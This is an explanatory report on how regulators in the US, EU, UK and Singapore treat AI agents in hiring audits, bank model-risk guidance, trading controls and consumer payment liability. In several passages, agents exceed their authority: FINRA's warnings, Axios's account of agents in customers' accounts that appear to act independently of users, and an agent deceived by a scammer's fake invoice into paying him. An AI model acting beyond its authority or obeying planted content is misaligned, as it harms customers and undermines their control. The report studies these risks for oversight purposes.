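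Draft rules from August address some problems typical of agent networks. They extend duties to "midstream developers" and define both material influence and meaningful human review, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog. The vendor that built a scoring agent on another company's model seems to fit the midstream category. The state also asked for comments on how to divide responsibilities when a deployer relies on a tool that a vendor operates (Ogletree Deakins, 2026). It scheduled a public hearing for October 26, which left firms little time to prepare for the January start date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay that date.

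### Do mandatory audits work?

New York City has the longest experience with a compulsory audit of this kind. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

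The audit compares selection rates. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

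The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software. Others may have used it but decided the law didn't cover them, because it applies only if the software's output carries more weight than any other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. Employers judge this for themselves, and outsiders can't see how they decided. The researchers therefore called the result "null compliance", meaning that the absence of a report proves neither compliance nor a violation.

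The compliance rate depends heavily on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If 10% did, the 18 reports would mean 46% compliance among 39 employers. If half did, the rate would be only 9%. The study doesn't establish how many did. It does show that a job applicant had very little chance of finding an audit, which matters because the law relies on public disclosure to protect applicants.

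The published audits may also give too favorable a picture. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair. But an employer with a bad result could stop using the tool, or decide that the law didn't apply to it, and publish nothing.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential noncompliance. The department acted mainly on complaints, and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls did not reach the right place.

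The 17 instances are only potential violations, and the 32 companies they come from may not be typical, so they don't give a violation rate for the whole city. But they show that the department missed problems that other reviewers found in the same material. The shortage of complaints is even weaker evidence of compliance, because an applicant who never learns that software rejected her has no reason to complain.

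Together, the study and the comptroller's audit show that the city designed and enforced this law poorly. Neither compared the treatment of applicants with and without a bias audit, so they don't show whether such audits make hiring fairer.

Agent networks would worsen the same weakness. An employer could divide hiring among five agents and argue that no single agent's output outweighs the others, although together they reject most applicants before a person sees them. A regulator could prevent this by testing the agents' combined results and requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such tools. An employer that filed no declaration would then be in breach, and inspectors could detect a false declaration by checking the employer's logs.

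## What financial supervisors expect

Financial supervisors license firms, send examiners to inspect their records, and can order changes before anyone loses money. They don't have to wait for a firm to publish an audit or for a customer to complain. They also have long experience with software that acts faster than a firm's staff can follow, because share trading was automated well before refunds or loans were.

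### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, explained the causes in a 2013 order.

Knight had updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened, the marker started Power Peg on the eighth server, which still had the old code. Power Peg should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter it relied on and had not retested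 the function. From 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders. The $4,800 refund went wrong in much the same way, because the payments agent that sent the money didn't check the service agent's $500 limit.

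The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which it had adopted in 2010. The rule covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. A broker must set credit or capital limits in advance, and its systems must block any order that exceeds those limits or looks wrong in price or size before it reaches the exchange. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule, and the SEC found Knight's 2012 certification inadequate. The SEC had to show only that Knight's controls were not reasonably designed, not that Knight meant any harm or that a customer had lost money.

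### What trading rules offer for agents

The EU has more detailed rules on algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018 under MiFID II, its main law on investment firms. A firm must test an algorithm away from live markets, then release it with limits such as caps on the number of securities it trades and the value of its orders. The firm must stress-test its systems with twice the highest message volume of the past six months. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so five seconds would have cost it roughly $850,000.

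The firm also needs an emergency stop that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, and must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. High-frequency traders must keep time-ordered records of every order, including cancelled ones, for five years. A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for meeting these rules.

Most of this carries over to the refund agents, with some adjustment.

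| Trading rule | Equivalent for the refund agents | What is harder for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limits checked before each order | A cap on each refund and on the hourly total | Many actions, such as an email, have no amount to check |
| Separate testing and limited release | Replay old disputes, then start with a few customers | The same input can produce different actions |
| Emergency stop | Cancel queued payments and access tokens | The vendor's agent may continue, and the bank can't recall a disclosure |
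| Time-ordered records | Record every handoff | No common format, and several firms hold the records |
| Direct control of the checks | The bank runs the checks on the vendor's figures | The bank can't see how the vendor's agent works |

The first row matters most. An exchange order has a price and a quantity in a fixed format, so ordinary software can compare it with a limit. Payments are similar, so the trading rules suit a payments agent well. These rules help much less with an agent that gives a customer misleading advice in grammatical, polite English.

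Knight also bore its own loss, and within months it had agreed to a merger. A trading firm therefore has a strong reason to install limits even if no rule requires them. But when a bank's agents wrongly refuse loans, most of the harm falls on the applicants. The bank may lose little, so supervisors can rely less on its self-interest to prevent these errors.

### The American guidance that left agents out

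American bank supervisors have long treated errors in a bank's calculations as "model risk". In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't apply such theories. It also excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are novel and changing rapidly.

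Because of these exclusions, the guidance may cover only part of a chain of agents. The bank in the earlier example refused a loan because a vendor's agent returned a credit score of 540, below the cutoff of 600 applied by the bank's lending agent. The vendor's agent might use a generative model to read the applicant's bank statements and a conventional statistical formula to calculate the score. The guidance would cover the formula, but not the generative model, which could ruin the score by misreading a table, or the cutoff, which is a fixed rule. A bank that validated only the formula could find the formula sound and still refuse applicants it should have approved.

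Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a post on a software vendor's blog, argues that the old principles on roles, policies and independent audit apply to agents with little change, but the principles on validation don't. Validation tests whether an estimate is accurate, whereas an agent takes an action, and the bank has to know whether that action was authorized and whether it can be reversed. The refund supports this argument because the payments agent made no estimate. It sent the exact amount it received, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of accuracy.

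The April guidance places few demands on banks, even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticize a bank for failing to follow it. The OCC (2026) announced that the three agencies would soon ask for public comments on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

### AI in routine examinations

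Agents are still subject to bank examinations despite the exclusion. Examiners review how a bank manages its operations, suppliers and legal compliance, and an agent that sends payments falls under all three. Stanley (2026) made this point in June in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, arguing that banks still had to deal with the risks even though regulators had signaled that AI was moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical.

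*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, proposes that a bank should be able to produce an auditable inventory of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work devices. An examiner might ask for this inventory first. A bank that bans unapproved tools would also need evidence that employees follow the policy. Both the inventory and the evidence would be hard to produce for agents, because an employee can start one from a personal account in minutes.

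State supervisors acted before the federal agencies did. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published questions that examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request, and risk tiers in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, most of them small. The OCC supervises the largest banks, such as JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, which have national charters.

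### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC published its own examiners' guide on November 4, 2026, as Bulletin 2026-54. Goodwin had predicted guidance of this kind in May in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), after the agency warned in its half-yearly risk report that AI was making attacks on banks faster and more sophisticated.

The title of the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is misleading, because AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than people. The OCC follows a recent executive order that applies "Super Intelligence", or SI, to everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, along with its promise and potential. The term covers even a simple program that flags suspicious card payments, so the document is relevant to compliance officers at banks that have no superintelligent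 systems in the researchers' sense.

The document focuses more on generative and agentic systems than on conventional models, so it fills much of the gap that the April guidance left. The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars, and two of them appear under two pillars each.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system or agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
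| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Governance and accountability, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep operating | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
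| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation and auditability, supplier risk, internal audit |

#### Control follows consequence

The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use of AI by those consequences, how much the AI decides and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

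The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers, with a definition for each tier. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors that a bank may weigh when it assesses a use. They include whether staff can reverse a decision, its effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data, the scope of the agent's permissions, and its links to other systems. Applied to the refund, they give an order that a ranking by technical difficulty would miss:

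| Agent | Technical difficulty of its work | What it can do | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments agent | Low | Send up to $10,000 | High, since a payment is hard to recover |
| Service agent | High | Order refunds of up to $500 | Moderate if other agents apply its limit, high if they don't |
| Vendor's agent | High | Return a figure | Low alone, high if another agent pays whatever it returns |

The last row shows the danger of rating agents one at a time. The vendor's agent can't move money, so a bank might put it in the lowest tier, yet its error started the overpayment. The list of factors includes links between systems, but a bank can weigh only the links it knows about. The bank would do better to rate the whole refund process first, then give each agent at least the controls its part in that process requires.

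The OCC also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it takes effect, while a human "on the loop" monitors the agent and can step in. Monitoring counts as oversight only if the person can intervene in practice, which someone watching a screen could not have done at the speed of Knight's trades.

#### Accountability, auditability and reporting

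Under the accountability component, a bank may name an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI, keep a complete inventory, and require approval at important stages such as launch. The board may set a risk appetite for AI, meaning the amount of risk it will accept, though the OCC does not require a separate one. None of this assigns responsibility for handoffs between agents. If the refunds department owns the service agent and the payments department owns the payments agent, both owners can do their jobs well and still leave nobody responsible for the missing $500 limit. A bank could fix this by also naming an owner for the refund process.

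Documentation and auditability belongs to the assurance pillar, so its purpose is to provide evidence that controls keep working. A bank can document a $500 limit on refunds in a written rule, but to show that the limit works, it would need records of the software blocking larger refunds, either real or test ones. An examiner should worry more about a limit that has never blocked a payment than about one that blocks a few a week.

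Reporting under the OCC's framework is mostly internal. Reports to management may cover important uses and their owners, significant changes, exceptions to controls, incidents, compensation paid to customers, and concentrations, such as heavy dependence on one supplier. Separate laws and contracts determine when the bank must notify anyone outside the bank.

#### What legal force it has

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners must not treat AI as a separate category of risk. They may also use the framework for small community banks, but should adjust their review to the bank's size and complexity.

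Ignoring the framework is still risky, because the OCC can act against unsafe or unsound practices and breaches of consumer law, and the framework shows which facts its examiners may look for. If an examiner asks who can suspend the payments agent and nobody knows, the bank has not violated Bulletin 2026-54, but it may have an operational weakness that the OCC can order it to correct. The agency plans to update the document regularly, so a bank should note which version it used when it designed its controls.

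### Brokers and FINRA

FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision, has taken a similar position but can rely on more specific rules. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or mishandle sensitive data. It adds that long chains of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace, that general-purpose agents may lack knowledge of the industry, and that an agent trained toward a badly chosen goal may harm investors. It suggests that firms monitor what agents can access, track their actions and decisions, restrict what they may do, and decide where to require human approval.

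These are suggestions, but they rest on binding duties. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a brokerage firm to have a supervisory system, with written procedures, reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws. FINRA told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm that lets an agent answer customers' questions about investments must therefore supervise those answers, including any that a vendor's agent drafted.

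SEC rules also require brokers to keep business communications for at least three years, and some other records for six years or longer. The duty covers internal memos as well as letters to customers. It isn't clear whether a message between two of a firm's AI agents counts as an internal communication, so a firm that deletes such messages is taking a risk.

A broker must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or with an audit trail that allows someone to recreate the original after a change or deletion. A hash chain alone would not be enough, because it can reveal that someone changed a record but can't restore the original.

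Since 2017, FINRA has required the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing share-trading algorithms to pass an examination and register, so it knows who they are and can discipline them personally. This requirement has no equivalent for AI agents. An employee who rewrites a service agent's instructions has usually passed no examination and may not think of the work as programming.

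### Named managers in the United Kingdom

The UK holds individuals responsible more firmly than the United States does. Under the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, people in the most important posts need the regulators' approval. Each has a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business he or she answers for.

If a firm breaks a rule, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can act against a senior manager who was responsible for the activity and did not take the steps someone in that position reasonably could have to prevent the breach. The FCA has to prove both points. A manager who delegates work must choose an appropriate person and oversee the result. This rule is written for human delegates, so a manager can't satisfy it by assigning work to an AI agent. Somebody has to run the agent, and the manager has to supervise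 that person.

PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* points out that the regime has always allowed managers to rely on outsourcing and complex technology, provided they understand the risks and can produce evidence of their oversight.

The British bank TSB's move to a new computer platform in 2018 didn't involve AI, but it is an example of relying on too little evidence. Many customers lost access to their accounts after the move. A sister company ran the platform and relied on dozens of subcontractors. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on the sister company's assurances that it was ready without making sure that the bank tested those assurances properly.

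A manager whose bank relies on a vendor's assurances about its agents is in a similar position to Abarca. He had months to question his supplier, but an agent can bring in another company's agent during a single task, so the manager has to set the conditions for using outside agents in advance.

#### Who is responsible for the agents?

The regime does not give any post a duty to oversee AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, lists this among the most serious uncertainties for firms, which have to decide for themselves who is accountable. The head of retail banking might be accountable for refunds and the chief operating officer for technology. If an agent underpays refunds to 1,000 customers, each executive could argue that the other was responsible. The bank can prevent this by recording in both executives' statements who approves an agent's limits, who can stop it and who deals with the vendor.

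Addleshaw Goddard notes that the model risk principles for banks from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, SS1/23, predate the widespread use of generative AI and don't explicitly address all its risks. Banks therefore have to work out how far the principles apply to it. The American agencies excluded generative AI from their guidance.

#### The FCA's publications in October and November

The FCA has added explanations but no new rules. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on October 19, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervisory work, its discussions with industry and the programs in which firms test AI under its supervision. A summary of a Latham & Watkins report in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes the purpose as helping firms apply the existing framework to AI. The FCA also warned about "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's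 *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

Examples of this kind are useful because they come from real firms. But a firm that copies a practice the FCA praised elsewhere may have different customers and agents, so copying it doesn't prove that the firm took reasonable steps in its own case.

In its November 24 statement, which dealt specifically with agents, the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use agentic AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). It also told firms to communicate transparently with consumers (O’Hanlon, *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*, 2026).

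### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. The guidelines apply only to financial institutions and are separate from the voluntary framework for agents that Singapore's media and technology authority published. They explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents, so their scope is wider than that of the American model risk guidance.

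Under the MAS proposal, the board and senior management would oversee AI risk, and a firm with significant exposure would set up a committee drawn from several departments. Each firm would identify where it uses AI, keep an up-to-date inventory, and assess every use. It would then apply controls from design to retirement, covering data, fairness, explanations, human oversight, suppliers, testing, monitoring and changes. MAS would give firms twelve months to adapt after issuing the final text.

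MAS proposes that firms assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. The OCC discourages banks from rating risk by technical sophistication. The two approaches agree on the payments agent, because its impact is high however simple it is. They may differ on the vendor's agent, which can't move money but would score higher under the MAS proposal because its workings are complex and the bank relies on its figure. The higher score is the better result here. But a focus on complexity can also lead a firm to spend its time on an advanced drafting assistant while a simple agent sends payments unchecked.

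MAS guidelines are not law, and a firm commits no offense by departing from them, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it judges the firm's overall risk. The guidelines therefore carry more weight than the OCC's framework, which the OCC doesn't expect banks to measure themselves against.

### Flexible guidance or a standard to meet

Supervisors have good reasons to avoid detailed rules. Agents are changing too quickly for rules about particular techniques to stay useful for long. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. A small bank with one agent that sorts email also needs far fewer controls than a large bank whose agents send payments. The FCA's Mills Review also favored flexibility and proposed no separate rulebook for AI, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*.

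Critics accept that technology changes but want to know how much work is enough. In January 2026, a committee of British members of Parliament asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms consumers. In June, Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms, complained in a post, *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), that the regulator had told managers they were responsible but not what responsibility required. Aveni has a commercial interest in managers' worries, but its complaint is reasonable, because a manager can learn whether her steps were reasonable only after something has gone wrong, when the missing check looks obvious.

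A related problem is the wording of the American framework, under which a bank "may" document an agent's purpose and "may" test how to suspend it. A bank can learn from this what an examiner might ask, but not which answer would satisfy examiners in different states. Vague guidance also weakens a small bank's position with vendors. A vendor has to provide logs that a rule requires or lose the bank's business, but it can refuse if the bank cites only an examiners' guide that creates no requirements.

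Supporters of flexibility can answer that a precise standard encourages firms to do only the minimum. A bank required to cap refunds at $10,000 might do so without asking whether that limit made sense for a $480 dispute.

The market access rule avoids much of this conflict. The SEC required brokers to have limits that apply before an order leaves the firm, to control those limits themselves, and to have the chief executive certify them. It didn't specify how large the limits should be or which software to use. Financial supervisors could set the same requirements for any agent that moves money and leave the rest to guidance.

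Such a rule would not prevent every failure, since Knight was already subject to one when it lost $460 million. But the rule gave the SEC a definite requirement to enforce against Knight, which had a limit that wasn't connected to its orders. An OCC examiner who found the same fault in a bank's payments agent today would first have to show that it amounted to an unsafe practice or broke some other law.

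## When a customer's own agent moves money

A bank chooses its own payments agent, sets its limits and keeps its logs. A customer's personal agent comes from another company, and the bank has no say in how it works. If the agent logs in with the customer's username and password, the bank might not know that it exists.

Nobody has a good count of these agents. In a Darwinium survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders, 55% had seen legitimate agent activity tied to actions in customers' accounts (Digital Transactions, 2026). Some of the other 45% may not have noticed it.

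Suppose a customer gives her agent her banking password and asks it to pay her roofer's $2,000 invoice. A scammer has emailed her a fake invoice with his own account number. The agent mistakes it for the real one and sends him the money. She notices the next morning and calls the bank.

### What Regulation E protects

In the United States, a customer's claim against the bank depends mainly on Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It covers debit card payments and most bank transfers, but not business accounts or wire transfers.

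A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. When a thief uses her card or password, she loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if an unauthorized transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days. The bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorized. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a card, doesn't increase the amount she can lose.

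The customer loses this protection if she gave the person who made the transfer her "access device", which is a card, code or other way to start transfers. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) expressly includes a username and password in the term. The official commentary on Regulation E applies the exception even when the person does more than the customer allowed. Backbase, which sells banking software, gives the example of someone who borrows a card to buy a sandwich and buys a Tesla. The cardholder bears that loss unless he had already told the bank that the borrower could no longer use the card. The exception doesn't apply if the person obtained the card or password by robbery or fraud.

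### One $2,000 transfer, three readings

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so an AI agent can't be the person who started the transfer. A court would have to decide which human being or organization did.

It could treat the agent as a tool, like a browser, and conclude that the customer made the transfer herself. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's shopping assistant, though only under anti-hacking law. The transfer would then be authorized, and she would lose the full $2,000.

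The bank could argue instead that the company running the agent made the transfer. That company went beyond her instructions, but she had given it her password, so the exception applies and she again loses $2,000. This argument is weaker if the agent runs on her own laptop and the company never receives the password.

The customer's best argument is that the scammer started the transfer by giving her agent false information, and that she never gave him her password or any authority. If a court agreed, she would lose at most $50 and the bank would have to refund at least $1,950. But the scammer never had access to her account. If he had fooled her directly and she had sent the money herself, Regulation E would normally leave her with the loss, and it would be odd for her to do better because he fooled her agent instead.

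| Who started the transfer | Her loss if a scammer tricked the agent | Her loss if the agent paid the wrong roofer by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, using a tool | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| The company running the agent, with a password she gave it | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| The scammer | $50 at most | Doesn't apply, because there is no scammer |

The regulation therefore gives her little help when the agent simply makes a mistake. She could ask the wrong roofer to return the money or claim against the company that made the agent, though its terms may limit what it owes. If she had told the bank beforehand that the company could no longer act for her, its later transfers would be unauthorized and her position would be stronger.

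A less familiar part of Regulation E might make the agent's maker responsible. If a company issues customers its own means of access to their bank accounts and has no agreement with the bank, it takes on many of a bank's duties, including refunding unauthorized transfers. An agent's maker would probably reply that it issues nothing and only uses the customer's existing password.

Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks Lock Out AI Agents and Shift Losses to Customers*, interprets Regulation E as shifting the loss to customers who share a password. That is the more likely result under the current wording, but it is far from settled. Lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

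### The restrictions of autumn 2026

On October 13, when JPMorgan reported its quarterly results, chief executive Jamie Dimon said the bank would not let just any outside agent operate in customers' accounts, because of the danger to customers and the bank (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). Other large banks announced or confirmed restrictions within days. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) collects several of their statements.

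| Bank | Position on outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Restricts direct access to accounts |
| Citi | Bans agents from logging in or making transactions, but allows read-only access through approved providers |
| Bank of America | Limits access to consumer deposit accounts and wants a human to authorize money leaving them |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking agents from its platforms |
| Wells Fargo | Sets terms for using agents and reserves the right to block them |

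On October 22, Axios reported that large banks were detecting unauthorized agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had shared their login, which breaks most banks' rules. But some agents contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). CBS News interviewed the Axios reporter the next day in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

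The Axios story relies largely on unnamed sources and gives no figures for accounts affected or money lost. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. One bank executive told Axios that the bank struggled to tell agents apart or to know whether a customer had authorized one. That difficulty makes the missing figures less surprising. It also means an agent acting "independently" may have been following instructions the bank couldn't see.

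Wells Fargo changed its customer terms on November 24 (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, who is responsible for managing the tool's access. The full agreement seems to go further than this summary. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes it as saying that an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

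The word "initiated" matters because a transfer that the customer initiated can't be unauthorized under Regulation E. The clause treats the agent as a mere tool of the customer. But no contract can make a customer bear more of the loss from an unauthorized transfer than the regulation allows. If a court found that the scammer had initiated the $2,000 transfer, the bank would still have to refund the customer, though the clause might discourage her from asking.

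Wells Fargo already had a better model for delegated access. Under its May terms, a customer could appoint a human delegate, give that person view-only access or permission to make transactions, and later withdraw it. The customer was responsible for the delegate's transactions, even unwanted ones, unless the law provided otherwise. Each delegate needed a separate username and password, so the bank could tell who was acting and block a delegate without locking out the customer. The bank can do neither when an agent uses the customer's password. Banks could offer agents separate logins too.

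In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair. They may still decide that the policies are acceptable.

### Payment instructions that the customer signs

A panel described in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said banks still have to work out how to confirm that an agent has authority to act and who absorbs the loss when it makes a mistake. A payment instruction that the customer signs digitally would largely solve the problem of confirming authority and provide evidence for deciding who absorbs the loss.

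For the roofer's invoice, it could work like this:

1. The agent prepares a payment and sends the details to the customer's phone.
2. The phone shows her the payee, amount and deadline. She approves with her fingerprint, and the phone signs the details with a key that the agent can't use.
3. The agent sends the signed instruction to the bank.
4. The bank checks the signature, confirms that nobody has used the instruction before, and pays only if every detail matches.

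The instruction might contain:

```
payee:        Hill Roofing, account ending 4417
amount:       2,000.00 USD
valid until:  December 4, 2026, 18:00
uses:         1
```

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in September 2025, applies this idea to purchases through signed instructions called mandates. A customer who is present can sign the exact basket and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she can sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline. Card networks have related schemes, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets approved agents make card payments with a token that replaces the card number. For a transfer to a roofer, the customer's bank would also have to accept signed instructions, and a bank that offers only a password login cannot receive them.

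A signature settles some disputes better than others:

| What happened | What the signed instruction proves |
|---|---|
| She signed for Hill Roofing's account, but the money went elsewhere | The bank paid against her instruction |
| She approved the scammer's account number on her phone | She authorized that payment, but the invoice may still be fake |
| She signed "up to $2,000 for a roofer by Friday" and the agent picked the wrong one | The payment was within her limits, but she may not have wanted that roofer |

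Signed instructions would help banks at least as much as customers. Under Regulation E, the bank has to prove that the customer authorized the payment, and her signature on an instruction to pay the scammer's account would be strong evidence that she did. But she would no longer have to give anyone her password, so the bank would find it harder to argue that she had handed over access to her whole account. Checking the name on the account before she signs would do more to prevent the loss, since the name probably isn't Hill Roofing.

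Advance permission is the difficult case. An agent is most useful when the customer doesn't have to approve each payment, but the broader the permission she signs, the less it proves that she agreed to any particular payment.

### Britain's questions for banks and agent makers

In the UK, the FCA's November 24 statement asks firms to prepare for customers' agents by working out how they will recognize an agent, what consents are in place, what the agent may do, and how customers will get help if something goes wrong. It also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or sent from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

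These are the right questions, but the FCA left firms to answer them. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* calls for banks to adopt "know your agent" checks, modeled on the identity checks they run on customers. These checks require agents to identify themselves, which an agent doesn't do when it logs in with a customer's password.

British customers have more protection against scams. Since October 2024, UK banks have generally had to reimburse consumers whom scammers trick into sending bank transfers, though they can deduct up to £100. If the roofer scam had happened in Britain and the scammer had tricked the customer herself into sending £2,000, she would probably get at least £1,900 back. It is less clear that the rule applies when the scammer deceives only her agent.

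The FCA also warned companies that make agents that they may need a license. An agent that only gives information may not require one, but its maker has to check once the agent initiates transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions. Calling the business a technology provider doesn't remove the requirement, and a product that needs no license at launch may need one later as it changes (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). The maker of an agent that only reminds the customer about the roofer's invoice may therefore need no license, but would have to check whether it needs one if the agent paid the invoice.

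Licensing could help agent makers as well as restrict them. The UK already licenses companies that start payments from accounts held at other firms, and banks must generally give those companies access to the accounts. A licensed agent maker could use that access instead of asking customers for their passwords. The FCA plans a policy sprint on agents with firms and technology providers, but has not set a date.

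### Security and competition

Banks have a strong case against shared passwords. If a bank can't distinguish an agent from the customer, it can't set a lower limit for the agent and may not be able to tell the agent's mistakes from theft. Banks are also reluctant to pay for the errors of software they didn't choose. Read-only access avoids most of these problems, and Mills reports that most banks allow it or are moving toward it. Customers have long given budgeting apps such as Quicken this kind of access.

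The consumer's strongest argument is that she can do the least about the loss. A household may struggle to absorb a $2,000 loss, while a bank can spread fraud losses across millions of accounts. The bank can also spot patterns that she can't, such as forty customers paying the same new account within an hour. Experts interviewed in *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) want safeguards, limits and oversight for agents that move money. But if banks had to refund every mistake by an outside agent, they would have good reason to block all outside agents. A bank could refund the customer and then recover the money from the agent's maker, as it might from its own vendor, but it can do that reliably only if it has a contract with the maker.

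Agent developers can argue that the restrictions also protect banks from competition. According to a Financial Times report cited by Sunil, banks worry that agents could move customers' idle cash into accounts with higher returns. A customer with $20,000 in an account that pays nothing would earn $800 a year by moving it to one that pays 4%. An agent allowed to transfer money could do this in seconds, whereas a read-only agent could only point out the better rate. Beliūnas adds that some of the banks that block agents are helping to design an official route for Meta's agents, which could exclude smaller developers.

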